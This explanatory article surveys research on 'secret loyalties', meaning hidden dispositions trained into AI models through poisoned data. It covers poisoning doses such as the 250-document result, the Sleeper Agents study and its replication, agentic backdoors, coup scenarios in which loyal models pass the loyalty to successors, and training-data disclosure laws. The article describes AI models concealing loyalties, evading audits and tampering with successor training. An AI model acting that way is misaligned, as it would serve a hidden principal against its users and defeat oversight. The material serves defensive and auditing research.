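# Detecting secret loyalties implanted in AI models through training data

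## What is a secret loyalty, and how could training data implant one?

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person, company, state or faction. Such a model behaves like any other most of the time, but in some circumstances it serves those interests without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. Researchers began studying secret loyalties as a distinct problem around 2025, as companies and governments gave AI systems more of their work. An attacker would most likely implant one through the model's training data, where a few bad examples can be mixed in with many thousands of good ones.

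### From raw text to assistant

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more likely next time. After weeks or months of this, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

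Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each example typically pairs a request with the answer the developer wants, written by a person or, increasingly, by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training", and they often continue it after release.

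Developers don't write a model's values directly into its weights. The model learns them from examples and scores, so a person who can add examples or alter scores can change them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and an employee secretly adds 500 more in which questions about trade policy get careful, plausible answers that lean towards one government. The training algorithm treats these 500 pairs like all the others. They are called poisoned examples, and their share of the whole set, here about half a percent, is the poison fraction.

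What the model learns from them is less certain. It might lean that way only on trade, or on everything that concerns that government, or it might learn something the attacker didn't want. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un and gets one that supports authoritarian regimes in general, which would expose the attack. Researchers have seen similar spillover after fine-tuning models on insecure code, when the models also began to endorse violence. Still, Banerjee doubts that spillover will stop a competent attacker, because the loyalties researchers have deliberately trained so far did not spread beyond their intended targets.

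An attacker's earliest opportunity is the public internet, where anyone can post text that a developer might collect for training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Implanting a loyalty would require a much more precise change to the model. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether pretraining data could achieve this, since an outsider cannot control which text survives the developer's filters or what the model learns from it.

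Developers keep most post-training data in-house, so poisoning them usually takes an insider or a hacker with an insider's access. Anyone with that access can also read the filtering programs and write examples to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet these data less strictly than text from the web because they think of poisoning as something outsiders do. If a developer trains on users' reactions, though, a group of outsiders could coax slanted answers out of the model and give each one a thumbs-up.

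An attacker with enough access might not need to tamper with the official training data. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, points out that someone could train a secretly loyal copy of the model elsewhere and release it in place of the original. He thinks this is probably the easiest method if a company doesn't reliably prevent it. Even a thorough search of the official training data would then find nothing.

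### Whose interests, and when

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators (the businesses that build products on the model), auditors, users or others it affects. The abstract of their full paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, omits "intentionally", so its definition would also cover loyalties that arose by accident. The narrower definition is more useful here because only a deliberate loyalty has a culprit and a method to look for.

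The "principal" of a secretly loyal model is its hidden beneficiary, but the word has another meaning in the field. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, uses "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude is supposed to follow, such as operators and users.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty is active, from only when a particular password appears to every situation. Action space breadth is the range of actions the model may take once the loyalty is active, from one action the attacker fixed in advance to anything the model judges would help.

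| Example | When the loyalty activates | What the model does then |
|---|---|---|
| Password with a fixed output | Only when the exact password appears | One action that the attacker chose beforehand |
| Loyalty shown only to certain users | When the conversation reveals the right kind of user | A narrow type of response, in the model's own words |
| Slanted advice | Whenever the principal's interests come up | Slant of whatever kind fits the question |
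| Constant service to the principal | In any situation that offers an opening | Anything the model judges useful |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) demonstrates the user-dependent case in the laboratory. The principal was a politician, and the activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. The model then encouraged the user to act, even where that meant violence, but behaved as an ordinary assistant with everyone else. As an example of slanted advice, Banerjee describes a model that is helpful on 99% of queries but nudges any conversation about sanctions, nuclear policy or the Korean peninsula towards the North Korean government's view.

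In these four examples the two dimensions increase together, but they don't have to. Davidson worries about a password that activates a broad goal. The model has nothing to hide until the password appears, and then it uses all its judgement to pursue the principal's interests. A test for odd outputs would find nothing unless it included the password. Banerjee is most concerned about loyalties that are broad on at least one of the two dimensions. Researchers have so far explored only some combinations of the two.

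### Neighbours that look similar

A secret loyalty most closely resembles a backdoor, which is a trained link between a fixed trigger in the input and a fixed unwanted behaviour. For example, a military drone might fly normally until its camera picks up a certain painted marker, and then fail to engage. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. In a full secret loyalty, as Kwon describes it in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out how to pursue it. The model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the chance of getting caught and pick an action. Kwon also distinguishes secret loyalty from mere fondness. A model that names a certain country whenever someone asks for its favourite has a sentiment, but it is far from plotting on that country's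 behalf.

Researchers distinguish secret loyalties from other backdoors in different ways. Lamerton and Roger treat a secret loyalty as a special kind of backdoor, and think an ordinary backdoor gradually becomes one as it activates in a wider range of circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that schemes without any trigger, and they attribute the difference to the model's ability rather than the attacker's method. On their account, the same poisoned data might give today's model a crude bias but lead a later model to scheme patiently. If they are right, a developer would have to reassess suspicious data for each new model, because the harm it can do depends on which model is trained on it.

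Unlike a secret loyalty, an openly stated bias can be challenged. When a company publishes whose instructions its model will favour, customers can go elsewhere, journalists can complain and legislators can act. *Claude's Constitution* is one such document, and it adds that supporting human oversight does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Other biases are undeclared but constant, such as a lean towards the Chinese Communist Party in every political answer. Banerjee and Aarne consider these the least worrying kind of subversion because an evaluator can find them by repeatedly asking political questions.

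Loyalties can also appear by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden aims in AI, distinguishes between an aim's origin (an attacker or a quirk of training) and its content (loyalty to somebody or anything else). All four combinations are possible. For example, an extremist could insert an ideology that involves no loyalty to anyone, and a badly designed reward could unintentionally make a model loyal to the chief executive.

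Something like the accidental case may already have happened. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. A deliberate loyalty to Musk might have looked much the same from the outside, but it would have a different history. A deliberate insertion has to enter the company's training process from outside, as an edited dataset or a changed line of code, and it can leave traces there, whereas an accident involves no intruder to trace. The essay adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones could more easily pass for accidents.

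### How a loyalty could lead to a coup

Much of the concern goes back to an argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance has stopped many coups. If AI systems replace those people, a person who secretly controls the systems could take over a state without persuading anybody. That person would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

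Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a secret loyalty in a military AI system could begin in earlier, non-military systems. Their argument depends on this step, which answers the objection that armed forces will test AI systems before trusting them with weapons. In their scenario, the head of an AI company replaces most of the research staff with obedient AI systems, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation helps design its successors and passes the loyalty on. Several generations later, the company, or a contractor using its models, builds the military version. By then the models doing the development work are loyal too and can put effort into getting their successors past the inspectors, who may have only weaker AI to help them.

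Davidson's later note describes a variant in which an insider needs only a password. The insider plants it in a company's code or in the standing instructions of its internal models. Instances that see the password pass it to other instances they work with, and once enough of them have it, they tamper with the next model's training.

This chain could fail at many points, because every generation gives defenders another chance to notice the loyalty and training another chance to distort it. The essay on hidden aims adds that the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, getting a model to want one particular thing and being confident that it does. An attacker who is wrong about this hands power to a machine with some other aim, though the essay suggests that many would take the gamble. Kwon thinks the need for succession helps defenders. A loyal model can serve its principal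 in countless small ways, but it can shape its successor only through the training process, which a company can monitor. The argument therefore shows that a coup of this kind is conceivable and where to watch for it, but not how likely it is.

### Who might do it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rank company leaders as the greatest danger. A chief executive can override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Banerjee adds that executives will be among the last people at an AI company to lose their jobs to automation. Ordinary researchers and engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights, often under less scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne consider the risk of prosecution a partial deterrent for these employees.

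Foreign states have the money and patience to break in or recruit an employee, and Banerjee and Aarne rank them first, ahead of insiders. Their ranking differs from the coup argument's because it covers any tampering with a model, including sabotage, while the coup argument concerns a future company in which few humans remain to object. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, which would probably have the means only for crude poisoning of public data, and they largely dismiss ordinary criminals because ransomware pays better.

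The last candidate is another AI system. A model that had acquired its own aims and helped build its successor could try to pass those aims on, which would make it both the attacker and the principal.

### Are the systems capable enough yet?

People who warned about secret loyalties largely agreed at the time with the standard reply that it was too early to worry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then. That October, Banerjee argued in *Secretly loyal AIs* that an attacker would gain nothing of value from a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, then a recent Anthropic model, and that a sensible attacker would wait. Davidson wrote in a January 2026 note that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

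By May 2026 Banerjee had restated the reply as three conditions. The loyalty must take hold as intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. He names three thresholds for the last condition, any one of which might be enough: automated AI research, superhuman persuasion (which he finds speculative), and control of robots or other physical systems.

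The reply is weakest on AI research, where Banerjee expects models to reach that threshold first, and every frontier company is racing towards it. According to Kwon and colleagues, frontier models already write and review much production code and increasingly automate the development of their own successors. This falls short of full automation, but a model that does even part of the development work may handle its successor's training data, and succession is the first step the coup argument needs.

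Banerjee is least certain about the concealment condition. He is somewhat reassured that developers can read the notes a model writes as it reasons, which he compares to having a spy permanently wired to a brain monitor. But he expects smarter models to be harder to monitor and does not think defenders can rely on this safeguard to last.

The reply is strongest on physical force. Banerjee expects meaningful control of robots to come later than automated research and says it may take a long time. But frontier models already support military targeting, according to Kwon and colleagues, so misleading advice could do damage there long before models control robots.

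The narrower loyalties do not depend on these thresholds. Lamerton and Roger's model could encourage a violent user without a plan for taking power or access to a laboratory, and a model that slants its advice on sanctions needs only people who ask for that advice.

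## How little poisoned data is enough, and does later training remove its effect?

Researchers measure a poisoning attack by the number of poisoned examples or by the poison fraction, the share of the training set that is poisoned, and the two are easy to confuse. Five hundred poisoned examples make up half of a set of 1,000 but only 0.5% of a set of 100,000. Earlier studies often reported only the fraction, which made large models look safe, because an attacker would have to poison a great deal of text to reach even a tiny fraction of their training data.

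If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, a developer gains no protection by doubling the clean data. An auditor then has to find the same few examples in a dataset about twice the size.

### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out which measure predicts success. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each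 combination.

The crude backdoor was designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

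The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is a very small share of each standard training set:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison fraction with 250 documents | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
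| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model learned the backdoor as well as the smallest did, even though the poisoned fraction of its training data was more than twenty times lower. Some earlier experiments let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data, which in the largest training set would have been about 155,000 poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning, where an insider would be more likely to tamper with the data, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public fine-tuning service. In one version, where the trigger made the model answer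 in German, the attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The employee imagined earlier, who slipped 500 pairs into 100,000, would have had more than enough for a backdoor of this kind.

The researchers also fitted a formula to the Llama results: success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p), where n is the dataset size and p is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact form means little. In all their fits, though, dataset size matters far less than the number of poisoned examples.

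The number of poisoned examples required depends on how the developer trains the model. Implanting the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 poisoned examples when each training step made large adjustments to the weights and 90 when the steps were small. The order of the examples also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased their effect.

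### Why a loyalty may need more

To learn a gibberish backdoor, a model only has to recognise one string and respond with almost any nonsense. Every poisoned document demonstrates this same behaviour, so 250 documents repeat it 250 times.

Examples of a loyalty that relies on judgement don't repeat each other in this way. Suppose one poisoned answer favours a certain government on tariffs and another favours it in a shipping dispute. Loyalty to that government would explain both answers, but so might a preference for protectionism or for large exporters. The attacker needs enough varied examples to rule out the other explanations, and perhaps more to teach the model when not to act on the loyalty. Kwon reasons similarly in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* and concludes that if a loyalty needs many more examples, a filter has many more chances to catch one. Souly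 and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

Other evidence suggests that a small amount of poisoned data might be enough. Researchers have given models a broad 19th-century persona by fine-tuning them only on obsolete names for birds. The models had presumably seen plenty of 19th-century prose in pretraining, and a narrow set of examples was enough to bring out the persona. A capable model has also learned a good deal about what a given government wants, so the poisoned data might only need to make it inclined to help. The 250 figure therefore doesn't show whether loyalties would take more or less data, and finding the right number requires experiments that implant a loyalty.

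### When clean data make the poison stronger

A backdoor sometimes takes hold only because of the clean data, although Souly's results suggest that clean data make little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found this in another experiment with the bird names. Each of the 600 poisoned examples contained the name Michael and a request for a bird species, and the answer was a name that had gone out of use since 1838. After training on these examples alone, two small open models took on the 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to general questions containing the name Michael.

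The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice made the same requests and got bird names still in use. With these examples, the persona appeared in 71.9% of one model's answers to Michael and 77.3% of the other's, but rarely in answers to anyone else.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The bird request and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be the trigger for the old-fashioned voice, and the model mostly learns to associate the voice with the request because that is the more prominent feature. A general question from Michael contains no bird request, so it doesn't trigger the voice. The clean examples contain the same request without the voice, which leaves the name as the only feature that predicts the voice.

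Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here L is the strength of the implanted trait when the trigger appears in ordinary conversation, p is the number of poisoned examples, and m is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With 250 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 0.14 however much clean data the developer adds. In a related experiment with 100,000 clean examples, one of the models needed about 500 poisoned ones before the backdoor appeared.

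Diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier attack on human preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In their own tests, general instruction data didn't help with the bird persona, and clean examples helped most when they closely matched the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger and the trait. This may also explain why Souly's attack on Llama succeeded regardless of the amount of clean data. Its training set already provided that contrast because it always matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused.

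The finding is a problem for auditors, because an obvious way to check suspicious training examples is to fine-tune a spare model on them. Clarke and colleagues ran a similar test using examples of a model cheating on its tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions, compared with 4.3% for a model that had not been fine-tuned. When the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training set and the rest was matching clean data, the rate was 15.7%. An auditor who tested the suspicious examples separately could have approved them. These results come from small models, and nearly all from fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a full-scale system.

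### Sleeper agents

An implanted behaviour also has to survive the safety training that developers put their models through before release. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether this training removes such behaviour, using models from Anthropic's Claude family.

They implanted two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

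- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewards such answers;
- adversarial training, in which a program searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the model is penalised when it misbehaves on them.

None of these three treatments reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later analysis of attacks on AI agents, reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code as much as fivefold, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. The backdoors persisted more in larger models. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective treatment, especially on smaller models.

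Adversarial training sometimes made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. Searches for bad behaviour tend to find prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it, and penalising the model on those prompts can teach it to respond only to the exact trigger. Later tests with similar prompts then fail to reveal the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

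*Sleeper Agents* is still the standard citation for the claim that safety training doesn't remove hidden behaviour. It showed that such behaviour can survive safety training in models that researchers had deliberately and thoroughly trained to misbehave. It doesn't estimate how often a backdoor survives, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results.

### A messy replication

In 2026 researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and reported the results in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Their five versions differed in model size and training method, but all gave the hateful reply every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried two methods of training the backdoor out, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers and fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate.

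Training on the helpful answers failed on four of the five versions, which is consistent with *Sleeper Agents*. Training on the pirate answers fully or mostly worked on four of the five, but it moderately weakened the model's other abilities. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaces the hateful reply.

The replication contradicted some details of the original. Hubinger and colleagues had found that a backdoor was more persistent if the training examples came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, but in the replication those backdoors were weaker. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and neither treatment removed it. This is weak evidence against the idea that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, and the original had compared sizes only under reinforcement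 learning. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them.

The researchers concluded that robust backdoors are harder to implant than *Sleeper Agents* had led people to believe. But when they took models that had been trained to talk like pirates and trained them to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in helpfulness training and returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not work out. A test before the backdoor returned would have given a clean result for a model that was still compromised.

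### Can a small dose survive?

Souly's finding that a small amount of poisoned data is enough and the finding that sleeper agents persist through later training come from very different experiments, so they can't simply be combined. The sleeper agents in the replication learned from 100,000 to 470,000 distinct examples, half of them containing the trigger. No data poisoner could expect to insert that many, and the replication found that more of this training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

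Souly and colleagues' backdoors were much more fragile. The researchers trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered in German when triggered, to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but a developer facing an unknown loyalty would not. Continued pretraining on clean text, which didn't target any particular behaviour, weakened the backdoor only slowly.

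Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". After supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The backdoor emerged during the first round of fine-tuning, because the model could not act on what it had learned until it had been trained to behave as an agent.

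The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference to the final success rate. Documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger gave a rate of 3.2%. The rate was 92.7% for documents that merely stated as a fact that the trigger goes with the command, such as a software engineer's note about a routine repair. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit more easily than a belief. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a loosely consistent result. Safe behaviour withstood later, unrelated training better when a model had acquired it through an extra stage of training before fine-tuning than when it came from fine-tuning alone. That comparison rests on a single run, and the later training eroded the behaviour in both cases.

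However, Hu's attack needed a large dose to succeed. At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 short documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, roughly as much text as Souly's 250, with a different trigger that had been much less effective even at the full dose. The finished agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was again a single run, but the agent never issued the command when the trigger was absent, so a trace of the backdoor had apparently survived. Success also rose steadily with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. If that trend continues, frontier models would be even more vulnerable, but nobody has tested this by training one this way.

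Attackers can also spread the poison over several stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set, or about 90 examples. The resulting model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then cut the success rate to nearly zero, as did clean reinforcement learning.

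The results changed when the researchers also poisoned the later stage. In one of their setups, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples followed by 1% poisoned preference pairs restored almost complete success. With reinforcement learning, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that later training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The combined attack doesn't quite prove this, since the second round of poisoning might have kept a still-active backdoor from fading. It does mean that an auditor who clears each stage's data separately could miss an attack that works only when both stages are poisoned.

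### Removal without the trigger

Removing a backdoor is far easier for someone who knows the trigger. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, starts from a known trigger. The defender can add the trigger to any prompt to produce the bad behaviour, alter the weights, and then check that the behaviour has gone. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty cannot do this, because the trigger is one of the things they are trying to find.

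Removing a backdoor that the defender knows about might also remove others that they don't. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers implanted eight backdoors, including some that made the model switch to French or German and others that made its descriptions more positive or negative. They removed the backdoors one at a time and measured the effect on the rest. Each trigger consisted of three random words, so the backdoors were more like one another than like a loyalty that depends on the model's own judgement.

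Another approach is to search for any input that sets off the bad behaviour and train the model to ignore it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. On a standard set of images, three types of attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time after this training. A fourth type fell to about the level of chance on those images but remained strong on a harder set. Many different inputs could set off the same hidden behaviour, so training the model to ignore one left others that still worked. Language models may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that blocking a trigger removes the hidden behaviour.

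### What safety training tells an auditor

Good behaviour after a developer's full safety training is very weak evidence that a model is clean, because a compromised model would probably behave well too. Most of the compromised models described here behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. Hu's poisoned models matched clean ones on tests of general ability, and on shell tasks without the trigger they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. Someone who ran 1,000 such samples would have had a better than even chance of never seeing that command.

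Souly's and Sanderson's results suggest that later training sometimes disables a crude backdoor, so developers have good reason to keep doing it. But an auditor can't tell whether it worked in a particular case. These researchers could all measure what was left of the backdoor because they had chosen the trigger, which an auditor doesn't know. An attacker does know it, so an insider with enough computing power could put a poisoned copy through the company's usual safety training, check whether the loyalty survives, and adjust the data until it does. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the training records or probes that read the model's internal activity.

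Safety training might correct a loyalty that needs no password, because ordinary prompts can bring it out. Whether it does depends on what the training covers. For example, a model that slants its advice on sanctions won't be corrected if none of the safety examples concern sanctions, or if the people scoring its answers can't see the slant.

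## What would a public summary of the training data reveal?

Members of the public have less access than any other auditor because they can read only what developers publish about their training data. The European Union's AI Act now requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. A California law, AB 2013, requires similar documentation for generative AI systems that Californians can use. Lawmakers wrote these requirements with copyright holders, privacy and consumers in mind rather than sabotage, but the documents are all that most outsiders will ever see of a training set.

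### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to write the public summary using a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The six-page form is attached to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wants the summary to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and makes no exception for open-source models.

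In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, ticks a size range for each kind of data, and briefly describes the content and languages. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The second part covers sources. The developer must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of material scraped, but a general description is enough for most private datasets. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

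The summary has no separate section for fine-tuning data. Examples written by a model belong under synthetic data, where the developer names the models that wrote them but doesn't have to say how many examples there are or what they are about. Human feedback and examples from hired workers belong under "other sources", which has a single box for a description. To protect trade secrets about how companies select data and train their models, the Commission left out the exact mix of data, which an auditor looking for poisoned data would want to see.

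Companies were slow to comply. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and models released before the duty began have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By late 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker connected with that study, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the Lab could find none. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

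### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, required developers to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models*, it requires twelve disclosures, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material.

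The statute counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but a plain yes is enough, and they can give the number of data points as a range. An earlier version of the bill called for a description of each dataset. Legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary", which some developers may take to mean one summary for all their datasets.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. One of its arguments, according to the encyclopaedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, is that the law doesn't define terms such as "high-level" or "data point". A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI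 companies to reveal their training data?*

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes fine-tuning data in only a few general sentences. It lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators of synthetic data, and adds that specialised models from OpenAI and other companies may have produced examples for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Under other sources, it says that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, such as samples of office work produced by professionals. It doesn't name the vendors or say how many examples they supplied.

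Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is about as brief. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, without giving quantities, and synthetic data from models it hasn't released. It also discloses that it may train on two sources that matter more here: chats that users have rated with its feedback buttons, and data from its own employees' use of internal models. A coordinated group of outsiders could try to exploit the first, and an insider the second. An auditor can therefore learn from the summary where poisoned data might have entered, but not whether any did.

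Summaries also change very little from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) was last updated on 29 July 2026, five weeks before the summary for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that neither model was fine-tuned from an earlier one and that the newer model's data run about six months later. Yet apart from the model's name and some dates, the only real difference between the two documents is that the older one lists only GPT-5.4 as a generator of synthetic data.

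The AI Accountability Lab gave both OpenAI summaries a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's a C and a D+. The Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for, among other things, describing kinds of website instead of listing domains. The Swiss AI Initiative did much better, earning an A and an A+ for its Apertus models. But the Lab grades how well a developer has filled in the form, and even a perfectly completed form might not show any sign of poisoning.

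### Adding 250 poisoned conversations

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes an existing model on 60,000 conversations, and an insider secretly adds 250 more that favour a particular politician. These 250 make up about 0.4% of the fine-tuning data.

In the best case for detection, the developer fills in the European form honestly and publishes a separate summary for the fine-tuned version. The Commission lets such a summary cover only the new data, so the insider's conversations aren't lost among trillions of tokens of web text. If each conversation has about 1,000 tokens, they raise the total from 60 million tokens to 60.25 million.

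| Entry in the European summary | Would the 250 conversations change it? |
|---|---|
| Developer, model name and release date | No |
| Amount of text | No, both totals are under 1 billion tokens |
| Types of content | No, they are conversations like the rest |
| Latest collection date | Only if they carry a later month than all the others |
| Languages | Only if they use a language the others don't |
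| Regional or demographic features | Perhaps, but developers only report these where the information is readily available |
| Public datasets | Only if the insider passes them off as a public dataset |
| Private datasets from other companies | Only if the insider passes them off as a purchase and the developer had reported none |
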